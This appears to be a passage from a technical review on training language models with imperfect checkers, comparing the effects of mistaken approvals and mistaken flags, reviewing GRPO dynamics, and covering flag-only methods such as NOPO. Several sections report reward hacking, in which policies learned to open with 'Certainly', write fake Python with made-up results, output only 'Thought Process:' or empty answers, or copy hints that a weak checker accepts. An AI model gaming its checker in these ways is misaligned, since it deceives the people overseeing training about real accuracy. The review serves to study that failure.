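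*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that some good answers are more likely to be confirmed than others. Its confirmed class is answers that users copied, liked or shared. Users may copy a good factual answer into a document but seldom copy a good reply in casual conversation, so a missing copy means different things in the two settings. The method trains one estimator for whether the user liked the answer and another for whether the user would act on it, then multiplies the two to get the chance of a copy.

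The researchers simulated this feedback on three datasets with known ratings. They measured R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average rating. On a safety dataset, treating every uncopied answer as bad gave 0.55, Kiryo and colleagues' method gave 0.65, and modelling the uneven feedback gave 0.79. On a dataset of helpfulness ratings, the same three methods gave 0.12, 0.28 and 0.31.

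Those gains show that modelling uneven feedback can help, but not that the method always identifies the right explanation. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes correct estimates of how likely each user was to like the answer and how likely they were to act. Copies alone determine only the product of these two probabilities, so many pairs of estimates would fit the same data.

Kobayashi and colleagues come closest to trusting only the flags. They treat a medical problem as confirmed if a radiologist mentioned it in a chest X-ray report. An unmentioned problem may be absent, or the radiologist may have left it out. When two radiologists re-examined a sample of the images, they found that reports often omitted problems. The reports omitted cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in 14 of the 32 cases where at least one of the two radiologists saw it.

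Kobayashi and colleagues trained models on pairs of reports that were nearly identical, except that only one mentioned a particular problem. Unlike ordinary comparisons, these pairs can have one-sided errors, because the two reports have fixed roles. If the original radiologist overlooked a problem, the training data wrongly favours the report that omits it. The researchers combined DPO with the unbiased risk formula to correct for this.

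In a controlled test, the researchers randomly deleted up to 30 percent of the mentions. Ordinary DPO missed more real problems as more mentions were deleted, while the corrected version still found about 76 or 77 percent. The researchers gave the corrected version the true share of images with each problem, which a developer would normally have to estimate. They also found that underestimating this share was safer than overestimating it, though it reduced the benefit. Du Plessis and colleagues calculated that the method fails if the assumed share is less than half the true one, so this advice holds only for modest underestimates.

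On real reports, the correction helped models find more of the problems that radiologists had omitted, but the test set of 500 images was too small to establish a consistent improvement. The correction did not help with cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). A statistical test showed that images where the report omitted cardiomegaly differed from those where the report mentioned it, so the mentioned cases were not typical of all cases. The test found no such difference for the other two conditions, fluid around the lungs and partial lung collapse.

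## Does reinforcement learning suffer more from mistaken approvals or mistaken flags?

Which mistake is worse depends partly on whether the overseer's errors are random or systematic. If they are random, mistaken approvals and mistaken flags both slow learning, and which slows it more depends partly on how often the policy fails. If they are systematic, mistaken approvals can do far more damage, because the policy can learn to produce the bad outputs that the overseer approves.

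### Random errors

As explained earlier, a checker that gives 1 for an approval and 0 for a flag, and errs at random, gives a bad output an average reward of a and a good one 1 − f, which equals a + J. If a share b of the outputs are bad, the group's mean reward averages a + J(1 − b), and subtracting it leaves

good output: (a + J) − [a + J(1 − b)] = Jb

bad output: a − [a + J(1 − b)] = −J(1 − b)

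The separate a has cancelled, leaving a gap of J whichever mistake is more common.

A developer might still hope to gain by giving flags more weight. Let q be the share of outputs that the checker approves, so an approved output has an advantage of 1 − q and a flagged one has −q. If the developer multiplies the flagged advantages by w, the average gap becomes

J × [(1 − q) + wq]

If 40% of the outputs for a prompt are bad (b = 0.4), half of the bad ones are approved by mistake (a = 0.5), and 5% of the good ones are flagged by mistake (f = 0.05), then the share approved, q, is 0.77. Doubling the weight of flags then raises the gap between good and bad outputs from 0.45 to 0.80. On average, a higher learning rate for that prompt would do the same, so unequal rates of random error are no reason to weight flags above approvals. The corrections for classifiers used unequal weights because a classifier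 has to draw a line between good and bad. Training a policy only requires that good outputs earn more than bad ones.

Reliable flags don't guarantee a strong signal either. In Xu and colleagues' study, models that checked their own mathematics made few mistaken flags, but they caught so few bad answers that J was at most 0.13, compared with 0.82 to 0.91 for public tests on code.

### How random errors affect the course of training

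Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model training as a continuous flow of probability between good and bad answers. In the simplest version, the share of bad answers to a prompt changes at the rate

db/dt = −η × (J/σ) × b²(1 − b)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above 0, bad answers die out. If J is 0, the policy drifts without improving, and if J is below 0, bad answers take over and performance collapses.

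In this model, a noisy checker with a positive J slows learning but doesn't change where it ends, provided that the policy sometimes answers correctly at the start and training omits the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. The first condition matters because training cannot amplify answers that never appear. With the penalty, the policy settles at a balance between earning reward and staying close to the original model. That balance depends on J, so longer training may not make up for a noisy checker.

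Mistaken flags slow learning late in training. If the checker never flags good answers, nearly every answer eventually passes, and the rewards hardly vary. GRPO divides by the rewards' standard deviation, so this small variation magnifies the push against the few remaining bad answers. Their share then falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time. If the checker wrongly flags any fixed share of good answers, the rewards keep varying however good the policy becomes, and the share of bad answers falls only as 1/t. Ten times as much training would cut the remaining errors a hundredfold without mistaken flags, but only tenfold with them. In practice, GRPO compares answers in finite groups, which limits the magnification. A single failure in a group of eight gets an advantage of −2.65, however rare failures are.

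Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on Python problems and randomly reversing some of the verdicts. The model solved 12.8 percent of new problems before training and 20.8 percent after training with accurate verdicts. It reached 18.6 percent with J at 0.7 and 13.4 percent with J at 0, but fell to 0.16 percent with J at −0.1.

Two other versions had J at 0.3. The model reached 16.0 percent when the checker flagged 70 percent of correct programs and approved no wrong ones. It reached only 14.6 percent when the checker approved 70 percent of wrong programs and flagged no correct ones, even though every flag was right.

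Mistaken approvals did more harm than mistaken flags in the experiment. This conflicts with Rad and colleagues' theoretical result that mistaken flags slow the late stage of training, although they say the experiment supports it. The model probably never got near that stage, since it still failed about four problems in five with accurate verdicts.

The σ in their equation offers a better explanation. At the start, about 87 percent of the model's programs were bad. The checker with only mistaken flags would approve about 4 percent of all programs, so σ would be 0.19 and J/σ about 1.56. The checker with only mistaken approvals would approve 74 percent, making σ 0.44 and J/σ about 0.68. These figures assume very large groups. In the experiment's groups of eight, the first checker's advantage shrinks to about 25 percent, because most of its groups would contain no approved program and so provide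 no training signal. Once fewer than half of the outputs are bad, mistaken flags weaken the signal more than mistaken approvals do.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues made a similar comparison on arithmetic problems in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). The table shows the percentage of test problems each model solved after training.

| Model and task | J with errors | Accurate checker | Only mistaken approvals | Only mistaken flags |
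|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, programming | 0.3 | 20.8 | 14.6 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, arithmetic | 0.5 | 85.6 | 82.2 | 84.1 |
| OLMo3-7B, arithmetic | 0.5 | 93.5 | 87.4 | 80.0 |

Mistaken flags harmed OLMo more than mistaken approvals did, while the reverse was true for the two Qwen models. The arithmetic models began with about 20 percent of their answers right and ended above 80 percent, so they passed through both conditions that the equation distinguishes. The equation doesn't explain why OLMo differed from the Qwen models.

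### A sweep that cannot settle the question

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python tasks with 25 combinations of mistaken-approval and mistaken-flag rates, each between 5 and 50 percent. Ten pairs of runs had the same two rates swapped. The run with more mistaken flags scored higher in six pairs, lower in three and the same in one. Gupta and Joshi cite the study as advice to prioritise precision, the share of approvals that are right.

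Plesner and colleagues warn against inferring a general preference from these runs. Each combination had essentially one run, and the way they added errors makes the two rates interchangeable. For each group of answers, their program decided once whether to turn every passed test into a failure, and separately whether to turn every failed test into a pass. If only one of these happened, every answer in the group got the same reward, and the model learned nothing about correctness from that group. If both happened, the ranking of the answers was reversed. Swapping a and f doesn't change the chances of an erased, reversed or correct ranking, so the differences within the ten pairs can't show which mistake is worse.

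Their other experiments better show how much random error training can tolerate. When they reversed the verdicts on whole groups at random, scores late in training stayed within about 1 percentage point of normal training at error rates up to 20 percent, and within about 2 points at 30 percent. The best score fell by about 8 points at 40 percent and 30 points at 50 percent, where J is 0.

Errors also did more harm when they were scattered across groups than when they filled whole groups. Reversing 10 percent of verdicts one answer at a time lowered the best score by about 4 points, while reversing every verdict in 10 percent of groups lowered it by about 1 point. A reversed group pushes training in the opposite direction, but there are nine correct groups to outweigh it. Scattered errors scramble the ranking of answers within many groups.

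Not every model tolerates reward errors this well. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0 percent on a mathematics benchmark after training with rewards reversed on 40 percent of questions, compared with 75.9 percent without errors. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30 percent of questions, even though J was 0.4, a value at which the theory predicts only slower learning.

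### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

The effects of the two mistakes differ much more when the errors are systematic. Egashira and colleagues asked models to work out sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with an accurate checker and added a rule that made it err whenever an answer had a certain feature. They distinguish three bad outcomes. In a delay, the model learns more slowly but ends up about as accurate. In a plateau, it improves and then stalls at a lower level. In a collapse, its accuracy falls.

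| Rule added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Flags correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Flags correct answers that lack the marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Approves wrong answers within 10 percent of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Approves any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Approves any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

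The systematic mistaken flags mostly delayed learning. In a more extreme test, the checker flagged every answer written in English, so it rejected nearly all correct answers at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that made the language detector misidentify its answers. Both then learned arithmetic.

The mistaken approvals made performance plateau or collapse. With the "Certainly" rule, the models opened with that word and then mostly reasoned correctly, but the reward gave them little incentive to improve further. With the "python" rule, they wrote what looked like a Python program, followed by a made-up result. Qwen had solved about 21 percent of the problems before training, and the training destroyed that ability.

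A checker that only makes mistaken flags never rewards a wrong answer. A policy can earn more by avoiding the flagged feature, but it still has to get the sum right. Under the "python" rule, an answer containing the word earns 1 whether it is right or wrong. Among those answers a is 1, f is 0 and J is 0, so the checker provides no information about which are right, even if its J averaged over all answers is high.

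That average can look excellent before training. Suppose 5 percent of a model's wrong answers contain the word. The checker then has a mistaken approval rate of 5 percent and a J of 0.95, and the theory of random errors predicts almost normal learning. But as training makes the word more common, the mistaken approval rate rises towards 100 percent and J falls towards 0.

The same reasoning explains the results when Egashira and colleagues made the "python" rule work only some of the time. When the checker approved wrong answers containing the word with 80 percent probability, J among those answers was 0.2, so a correct answer again earned more on average than a wrong one. Training slowed greatly but no longer collapsed completely. At 50 percent, the models did not exploit the rule and learned almost normally.

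A lower error rate can even produce a worse result. Egashira and colleagues tested a rule that approved wrong answers close to the right number, whether too high or too low, and another that approved close answers on one side only. The one-sided rule made fewer mistakes at the start, but final accuracy was lower, especially for OLMo. They suggest that it steadily pushed the models towards overestimating or underestimating.

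### Predicting the damage

Egashira and colleagues looked for features of a trigger that predict the outcome. One is how often the trigger appears before training. The other is conditional advantage, the average GRPO advantage of answers that contain the trigger, calculated with an accurate checker. It is positive when those answers are right more often than the model's other attempts at the same problems.

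They trained one model for each of 51 three-token phrases, with a checker that approved any answer containing the phrase. Four cases illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Starting frequency | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |

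Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. For example, "reason step by" came from the prompt's instructions, and the model learned to repeat them instead of answering. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before they could do harm, because the model was also learning to answer correctly and correct answers seldom contained them. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct answers and led to plateaus, whether they were initially common or rare.

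Gupta and Joshi summarise the measure as the trigger's conditional advantage multiplied by its starting frequency. This gives more weight to common triggers, but it cannot rank even these four cases by harm. The product is −0.017 for the phrase that caused the collapse and −0.008 for "let me verify", which did no harm, while both phrases with positive products caused plateaus. Egashira and colleagues keep the two factors separate. Calculating conditional advantage also requires an accurate checker and a list of suspected triggers, and a developer with an unreliable overseer may have neither.

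These rules were artificial, but Gupta and Joshi describe similar failures with ordinary language models as judges. One judge tended to approve answers that opened as if reasoning would follow, and 94 percent of the policy's outputs became just the words "Thought Process:". Another judge sometimes approved empty answers. Training collapsed in five of ten runs on mathematics problems, mostly into empty answers.

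### Why rising rewards can hide falling accuracy

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses how mistaken approvals spread when the checker never flags a good output. Approved errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the approved outputs, so the push towards them can strengthen as they become more common. Learning to produce good outputs may also make approved errors more or less likely, depending on what the two have in common.

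In one simulation, the result depended on what share of the approved outputs were bad at the start. At 10 percent, accuracy improved throughout. At 30 percent, it rose and then fell, and at 50 percent, it declined from the beginning. The reward rose in all three cases.

Moya and colleagues found the same pattern in a small language model that had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with those two right and the earlier ones wrong. After training, the checker approved 99.4 percent of the model's answers, but only 2.2 percent were correct. The error was very easy to exploit because the model only had to copy the hint, and the researchers had first trained it on examples that included such errors.

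They also prove that the ordinary training record cannot reveal this problem. The record includes every prompt, output, verdict and update, but it would look the same if all the approved outputs were correct. Finding the mistaken approvals requires outside information, such as rechecks by a trusted checker.

### Systematic errors that don't fit the pattern

Mistaken approvals can be systematic without being easy to exploit. Zhang trained two versions of a small model on 250 short Python tasks, with five runs of 400 steps for each version. One version was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing about a hundred extra ones. The training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests than with the extra ones. On new tasks, however, the model trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower, and the loss was unlikely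 to exceed about 0.75 points.

These errors were systematic, but they didn't reward any one trick that worked across tasks. On the task Zhang examined most closely, all 55 wrong programs that earned a reward were different. Untrained models already produced most of these kinds of wrong output, and Zhang found no sign of programs written to game the tests. The weak tests seem to have reinforced mistakes the model was already making rather than introducing new ones.

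This result is limited because the extra tests also rejected some correct programs, so neither version had an accurate reward. Zhang used models with no more than 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable model might find a trick that these missed. The loss also appeared larger, about 1.6 points, on tasks whose original tests were known to be weak, but five tasks accounted for most of it and it did not clearly recur in two other models.

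Egashira and colleagues found another kind of mistaken approval that was hard to exploit. Their checker approved wrong answers whose length fell within a certain range. Most models never learned to hit that range reliably, and the mistaken approvals mainly delayed learning.

Mistaken flags can also do lasting harm if the policy can't avoid them. A model can switch from English to Chinese, but it can't change the subject of the question. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a checker rejects every answer in some domain, training on that domain can at best produce a plateau. They did not test this, but it follows from how GRPO works, because the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail.

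Ordinary checkers cause milder versions of this problem. Gupta and Joshi report that in the *TinyV* experiments on mathematics, training with a rule-based checker gave a final score of 51.8, compared with 54.5 when a second model corrected the checker's mistaken flags. That loss is much smaller than a collapse, but it came from a checker that developers use in practice.

### What this means for one-sided trust

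In reinforcement learning, the case for trusting flags over approvals depends on whether the policy can exploit mistaken approvals. Discounting approvals may help little if a developer's tests miss unrelated bugs in unrelated programs. It could help a lot if the judge approves any output that begins with a certain phrase, even if few outputs begin that way at first.

Discounting approvals can stop training from directly rewarding an exploitable error, but it doesn't show which approvals are mistaken. The proof by Moya and colleagues applies here too, since flags are part of the training record. A policy that learns only to avoid flagged outputs may still move towards bad outputs that the overseer never flags.

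## What happens when a model is trained on flags alone?

A model can improve even when training only makes its flagged answers less likely. In experiments on mathematics and code, models trained this way solved more problems than before and kept more variety in their answers than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. On some tasks, though, they were much less likely to be right on the first attempt, and training could break down if it went on too long. A flag marks an answer to avoid but doesn't provide a better one, so the result depends on which other answers become more likely.

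### Where the lost probability goes

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, worked out the effect of a single flag. A language model writes one token at a time. The network gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Suppose a flagged answer contains a token to which the model had given probability p. Training then changes the logits in proportion to

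flagged token: −p(1 − p)

any other token, with probability v: +pv

Training against a flagged token raises the logits of the other tokens in proportion to the probability they already had. Suppose a model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first appears in a flagged answer. The logit changes are proportional to −0.25, +0.15 and +0.10. If training applied exactly those changes, the probabilities would become about 0.41, 0.36 and 0.23. An approval of the first token would reverse the signs and give about 0.59, 0.24 and 0.17, lowering both alternatives even if one of them also led to a right answer.

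The formula protects much of what the model has already learned. Most tokens in a wrong answer are ordinary words or correct steps, and if the model gives one of them a probability of 0.99, its logit changes by only −0.0099. Very unlikely tokens gain almost nothing. In the same example, an entropy bonus, a common way to encourage variety, would change the logits by about −0.17, +0.05 and +0.12, so the least likely token would gain the most.

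But relying on the model's existing preferences helps only if those preferences are good. The token with probability 0.3 gains the most whether it leads to a right answer, an undetected mistake or a refusal. Its lead over the other unflagged token also grows. If training repeats small steps until the flagged token falls to 1 percent, the other two end up at about 82 and 17 percent, whereas deleting the flagged token would have left them at 60 and 40.

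### Accurate flags on mathematics problems

Zhu and colleagues trained models on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight answers to each problem per round. A program flagged every answer that did not match the known solution. One version used only the flagged answers, another used only the approved ones, and a third used both but gave approvals a tenth of the weight. The researchers also trained models with standard algorithms, including GRPO.

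Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest scores 50 percent on both pass@1 and pass@256. A model that solves each problem one time in ten has a pass@1 of 10 percent, but its pass@256 is almost 100 percent. The table gives pass@k for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on new problems from the same collection (MATH) and on problems from a harder competition (AIME 2025).

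| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME pass@1 | AIME pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Approvals only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Flags only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, approvals at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, training on flags alone produced nearly the same first-attempt accuracy as GRPO and preserved the untrained model's pass@256. Training on approvals alone lowered pass@256 by almost 6 points. The AIME differences at 256 attempts are less certain, because the competition has only 30 problems and each one changes the score by 3.3 points.

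The contrast was sharper for Qwen3-4B. This model has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and the researchers trained it with that mode off. Training on flags alone brought its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0 percent, close to the 94.5 percent it scored with thinking on. Training on approvals alone did not improve its score. Zhu and colleagues think approvals reinforce whatever the model already does most often, which can suppress a better method it seldom uses.

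These gains came from preserving variety in the model's outputs, which stayed close to its original level when training used flags alone and fell quickly when it used approvals alone. They did not come from distrusting approvals, which were accurate. Programs that match answers against a key err mostly by flagging correct answers, so a developer who wanted to drop the less reliable verdict would have dropped the flags.

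Flags and approvals have very different effects in training, even when they sort the same answers into the same two groups. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) restates an old result that helps explain why. When a model learns from its own fresh answers, subtracting a constant from every reward changes how noisy the training signal is but not its average direction. Training on approvals alone amounts to rewards of 1 for an approval and 0 for a flag. Training on flags alone amounts to subtracting 1 from each, giving 0 and −1, so on average both push the model the same way.

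The noise still matters. Suppose that in the three-token example the 0.5 token is wrong and the other two are right. A flag on the wrong token raises the probability of both right ones, while an approval raises only the right token the model sampled and lowers the other. Over many samples both right tokens would gain, but with eight answers per problem, one may be approved more often by luck. That token then becomes more likely, so the model samples it more often and it receives more approvals. This could explain much of the lost variety.

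Zhu and colleagues used mainly Qwen models, which were already strong at mathematics, so the probability taken from flagged answers could move to good alternatives. Performance declined noticeably when they trained on flags alone for hundreds of steps, but not when they kept approvals at one-tenth weight. They suggest that long training may need some approvals, or that developers could train on flags alone as a warm-up. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) similarly concludes that training needs both correct answers, which sharpen reasoning that already works, and wrong answers, which encourage exploration.

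### Flags alone when approvals are unreliable

Xu and colleagues designed Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO), a method that trains on flags alone, for one-sided checkers. NOPO puts two limits on how hard training pushes against flagged answers.

One limit compares the model with a frozen copy from before training, called the reference model. The push on a flagged answer has strength

2σ(β × log(current probability / probability under the reference model))

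where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability, and β is set to 0.1. The strength is 1 when the two probabilities are equal and fades towards 0 as the answer becomes less likely. It fades slowly in terms of whole answers. Lowering the probability of each token in a 1,000-token answer by 1 percent makes the whole answer about 23,000 times less likely, and the push is then still 0.54.

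The other limit multiplies the push by the share of unflagged answers in the group. If 4 of 16 answers are unflagged, the multiplier is 0.25, and if none are, it is 0. The total push on a group is greatest when half of its answers are flagged. GRPO similarly applies no push when every answer in a group fails, and it pushes harder against each failure when more of the group passed. NOPO differs from GRPO mainly by giving approved answers no push of their own.

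Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on five benchmarks covering code, logic puzzles and mathematics, using only partial checks as rewards, and graded the models with full tests or known answers. Average pass@16 was 46.85 percent before training, 48.93 percent after GRPO and 52.86 percent after NOPO. Zhu and colleagues' method, which gives approvals one-tenth weight, reached 50.69 percent. The table shows results on two programming benchmarks by number of attempts.

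| Benchmark and attempts | Untrained | GRPO | Approvals at one-tenth weight | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, 1 | 25.04 | 37.23 | 22.39 | 26.87 |
| CodeContests, 16 | 41.18 | 43.75 | 47.63 | 50.47 |
| CodeContests, 512 | 51.05 | 48.54 | 63.60 | 66.95 |
| LiveCodeBench, 1 | 26.03 | 29.40 | 26.21 | 25.33 |
| LiveCodeBench, 16 | 34.44 | 36.17 | 38.52 | 39.61 |
| LiveCodeBench, 512 | 42.29 | 41.71 | 48.57 | 50.86 |

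With only one attempt, a model trained with NOPO is much less accurate than one trained with GRPO. On CodeContests, the first program was correct 37 percent of the time after GRPO and 27 percent after NOPO. On LiveCodeBench, NOPO left first-attempt accuracy slightly below that of the untrained model.

The gain at 16 attempts makes up for this only if someone can tell which of the 16 programs is correct. Pass@16 counts a success if any of them is correct, even if nobody can identify it. Identifying it is hardest when approvals are unreliable, and Xu and colleagues designed NOPO for those tasks. On CodeContests, the public tests would help a lot, because 83 percent of the programs they approved after NOPO training were correct. On TACO, nearly two-thirds of approved programs were wrong before training, so a user who chose a program that passed would often get a wrong one.

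The gain seems real. With 512 attempts, the NOPO model solved 160 of the 239 CodeContests problems, compared with 122 for the untrained model, and it failed on only two that the untrained model had solved. The main results are weaker evidence because the models were trained and tested on the same problems, although they never saw the hidden tests. Xu and colleagues also tested the models trained on CodeContests on three other programming benchmarks, where average pass@16 was 29.49 percent for NOPO, 23.30 percent for GRPO and 23.66 percent for the untrained model.

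Penalising flagged answers produced much of the improvement, even without the two limits. After training on TACO with a plain penalty, the model averaged 38.67 percent pass@16 on three other programming benchmarks, compared with about 33 percent before training. Adding only the fading made no real difference (38.53 percent), but adding the group multiplier as well raised the average to 41.44 percent.

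It is harder to tell how much of NOPO's advantage over GRPO comes from distrusting approvals. Zhu and colleagues found a similar gain in variety when approvals were accurate, and Xu and colleagues did all their training with partial checks, so their results cannot separate the effect of distrust from that of greater variety. The best evidence that distrust contributes is that, on CodeContests, the share of approved programs that were wrong rose under GRPO and fell under NOPO. Greater variety alone would not obviously explain this difference.

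Mistaken approvals still influence training under NOPO. An answer approved by mistake increases the group multiplier and gains some of the probability that flagged answers lose. Suppose a model asked for the Fibonacci function has a 50 percent chance of writing a program that fails the tests, a 30 percent chance of writing one that hard-codes the three tested answers, and a 20 percent chance of writing a correct one. If whole programs behave like the three tokens, penalising the failures raises the hard-coded program to 36 percent and the correct one to only 23 percent. This indirect push is weak when a shortcut is rare, so NOPO should protect against the sudden large rewards that GRPO can give a single mistaken approval.

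NOPO did better than GRPO in nine of ten comparisons across five benchmarks and two model sizes. The exception was OlympiadBench with the larger model, Qwen3-8B, where pass@16 was 76.97 percent for GRPO and 76.52 percent for NOPO. That gap is too small to show that GRPO is better. In that experiment the model checked its own mathematics and caught only 8.8 percent of its wrong answers, so NOPO had little to learn from. The published figures imply that about seven answers in each group of 16 were wrong, but on average fewer than one was flagged.

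In the eight comparisons on code and logic, where the checks caught at least a third of the bad answers, NOPO's advantage was between 3.0 and 6.7 points. It did not rise steadily with the catch rate. For Qwen3-4B, the advantage was 5.0 points on logic puzzles, where the checks caught 35 percent of bad answers, and 3.6 points on TACO, where they caught 88 percent.

Training on flags was also unstable in this study. Xu and colleagues trained for at most 150 steps and watched for a runaway increase in the randomness of the model's outputs. When one occurred, they used the last version saved before it.

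### Finding a direction to move in

Flags don't indicate what a model should do instead, so other methods that learn from them get that direction from a reference model, the model's own answers or a set of good examples.

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, derived a method called PMPO whose target is the reference model with the bad outputs removed. In the three-token example, the target is 0, 0.6 and 0.4. PMPO maximises

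α × (average log-probability of approved outputs) − (1 − α) × (average log-probability of flagged outputs) − β × (distance from the reference model)

When α is 0, the model learns from flags alone. The last term then determines what the model moves toward, because it rewards the model for keeping the outputs that nobody flagged. In the three-token example with a β of 2, the best policy gives the tokens probabilities of exactly 0, 0.6 and 0.4. When Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained on flags alone, performance depended heavily on β, and training could collapse if β was too low. Training on approvals alone was stable even without the last term.

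The researchers used PMPO to fine-tune Gemma 2B, a small language model. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers and a reward model ranked them. The best two counted as approved and the worst two as flagged. The model learned faster from both signals together than from either alone, but it also exploited flaws in the reward model sooner. Partway through training, it developed behaviour that made it do worse when GPT-4 compared its answers with the original model's. Learning faster from both signals is therefore a mixed benefit when some approvals are mistaken.

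Their robotics experiment shows how well flags can work when something else guides the model. A robot arm had to stack objects, and the training data contained 140,000 recorded attempts, many of them bad. The researchers labelled the actions in the first 40,000 attempts as good or bad.

| What the robot learned from | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitating all attempts | 24 |
| Approved actions only | 27 |
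| Imitating all attempts and approved actions | 26 |
| Imitating all attempts and avoiding flagged actions | 77 |
| All three | 93 |

The robot learned roughly what to do by imitation and learned which parts to leave out from flags. The researchers chose the data to make this effect strong and expect it to be weaker in more natural settings.

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, used the model's own answers to give training a direction. They worried that the preferred answers in safety datasets are often harmful too, so they kept only the answers that people had rejected. Their method, distributional dispreference optimization, makes each rejected answer less likely relative to the average of 11 answers the model generated for the same prompt. Averaging reduces the effect of any one bad answer.

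The researchers tested the method on Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, and measured harmfulness with a reward model (lower scores are better). They also asked GPT-4 to compare each version's answers with the original model's.

| Version | Harmfulness | Answers GPT-4 preferred to the original's |
|---|---|---|
| Original Alpaca | 1.36 | n/a |
| Full method | −4.27 | 61.8% |
| Without the model's own answers | −0.91 | 34.3% |
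| With its own answers, but no special instructions | 1.09 | 21.8% |

In the full method, the researchers gave the model instructions, including moral ones, when it generated its answers. Without those instructions, almost all of the improvement disappeared, and the result was worse than using no generated answers, probably because many of the generated answers were harmful. Although the human labels in this method were all flags, much of the guidance came from telling the model to behave well. The scores may also overstate how well the method works, because the reward model that measured harmfulness was trained on data from the same project as the rejected answers. However, human reviewers who compared three models on 200 prompts also found the one trained with the full method least harmful.

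Good examples mattered more for helpfulness. The full method slightly lowered Alpaca's helpfulness score, from −11.86 to −13.17. In a separate test on Phi-3-mini, another small model, the researchers added high-quality answers that GPT-4o had selected. The harmfulness score barely changed (−15.13 to −15.35), but the helpfulness score rose from −2.16 to 0.78.

KTO uses approved answers to steer the model, and it weights good and bad answers separately, so researchers can directly test giving flags more influence. Ethayarajh and colleagues tried several weights on a 7-billion-parameter model. With equal weights, it scored 52.6 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, up from 46.3 before KTO. When they halved the weight on good answers, so that each bad answer counted twice as much as a good one, the score fell to 30.5. When they doubled the weight on good answers instead, it scored 45.3. The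 "bad" answers had only lost comparisons with other answers, so real flags might have deserved more weight.

In another experiment, KTO still matched or outperformed DPO, which learns from pairs, after up to 90 percent of the good answers were thrown away. This is only weak evidence that a model needs few approvals, because each remaining good answer was given 13.33 times the weight of a bad one to compensate. With one good answer for every ten bad ones, the good answers still had a third more weight in total.

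Some of the most striking results for flags come from multiple-choice tests, where the list of options gives the model alternatives to a wrong answer. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trained one copy of a model to produce right answers to school science questions and another to produce wrong ones. They then chose the option that was likely under the first copy and unlikely under the second. The original model, Mistral-7B, scored 60 percent. Training on 6,615 right answers raised this to 66 percent, and adding the copy trained on wrong answers raised it to 81 percent. Increasing the number of wrong examples from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 points. Replacing the copy trained on right answers with the original model gave fairly similar results.

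A few hundred wrong answers cannot contain much of the science in the test, so the model must already have learned most of it. The wrong answers helped it separate true options from plausible false ones. This is much easier than writing a good answer from nothing. Hamdan and Yuret note that their combined model cannot easily generate text.

They also found that the model learned more from plausible wrong answers than from irrelevant ones. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, built on this idea by training a model to write convincing but wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Pairing these with correct solutions improved a model that had already been through reinforcement learning by about 2 points on average. Their method still needed the correct solutions, and it relied on known answers to recognise convincing mistakes. An ordinary overseer is most likely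 to miss such mistakes, so it may seldom give the flags that would teach the model most.

### Learning from answers that another model wrote

Zhu et al. and Xu et al. trained models on answers the models had just written. Developers often have older data instead, such as a previous version's answers and users' ratings of them. Researchers call training on such data "off-policy", and recent work suggests that approvals are more useful than flags for this kind of training.

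*Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) studies the baseline, the number that training subtracts from each reward. If 4 of 16 answers are approved, subtracting the mean reward gives approved answers +0.75 and flagged ones −0.25. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 changes these to +0.85 and −0.15, which shifts the emphasis towards approvals. The paper concludes from theory and experiments on language models that training on fresh answers can safely use both signals, while training on older answers works better with more emphasis on approvals.

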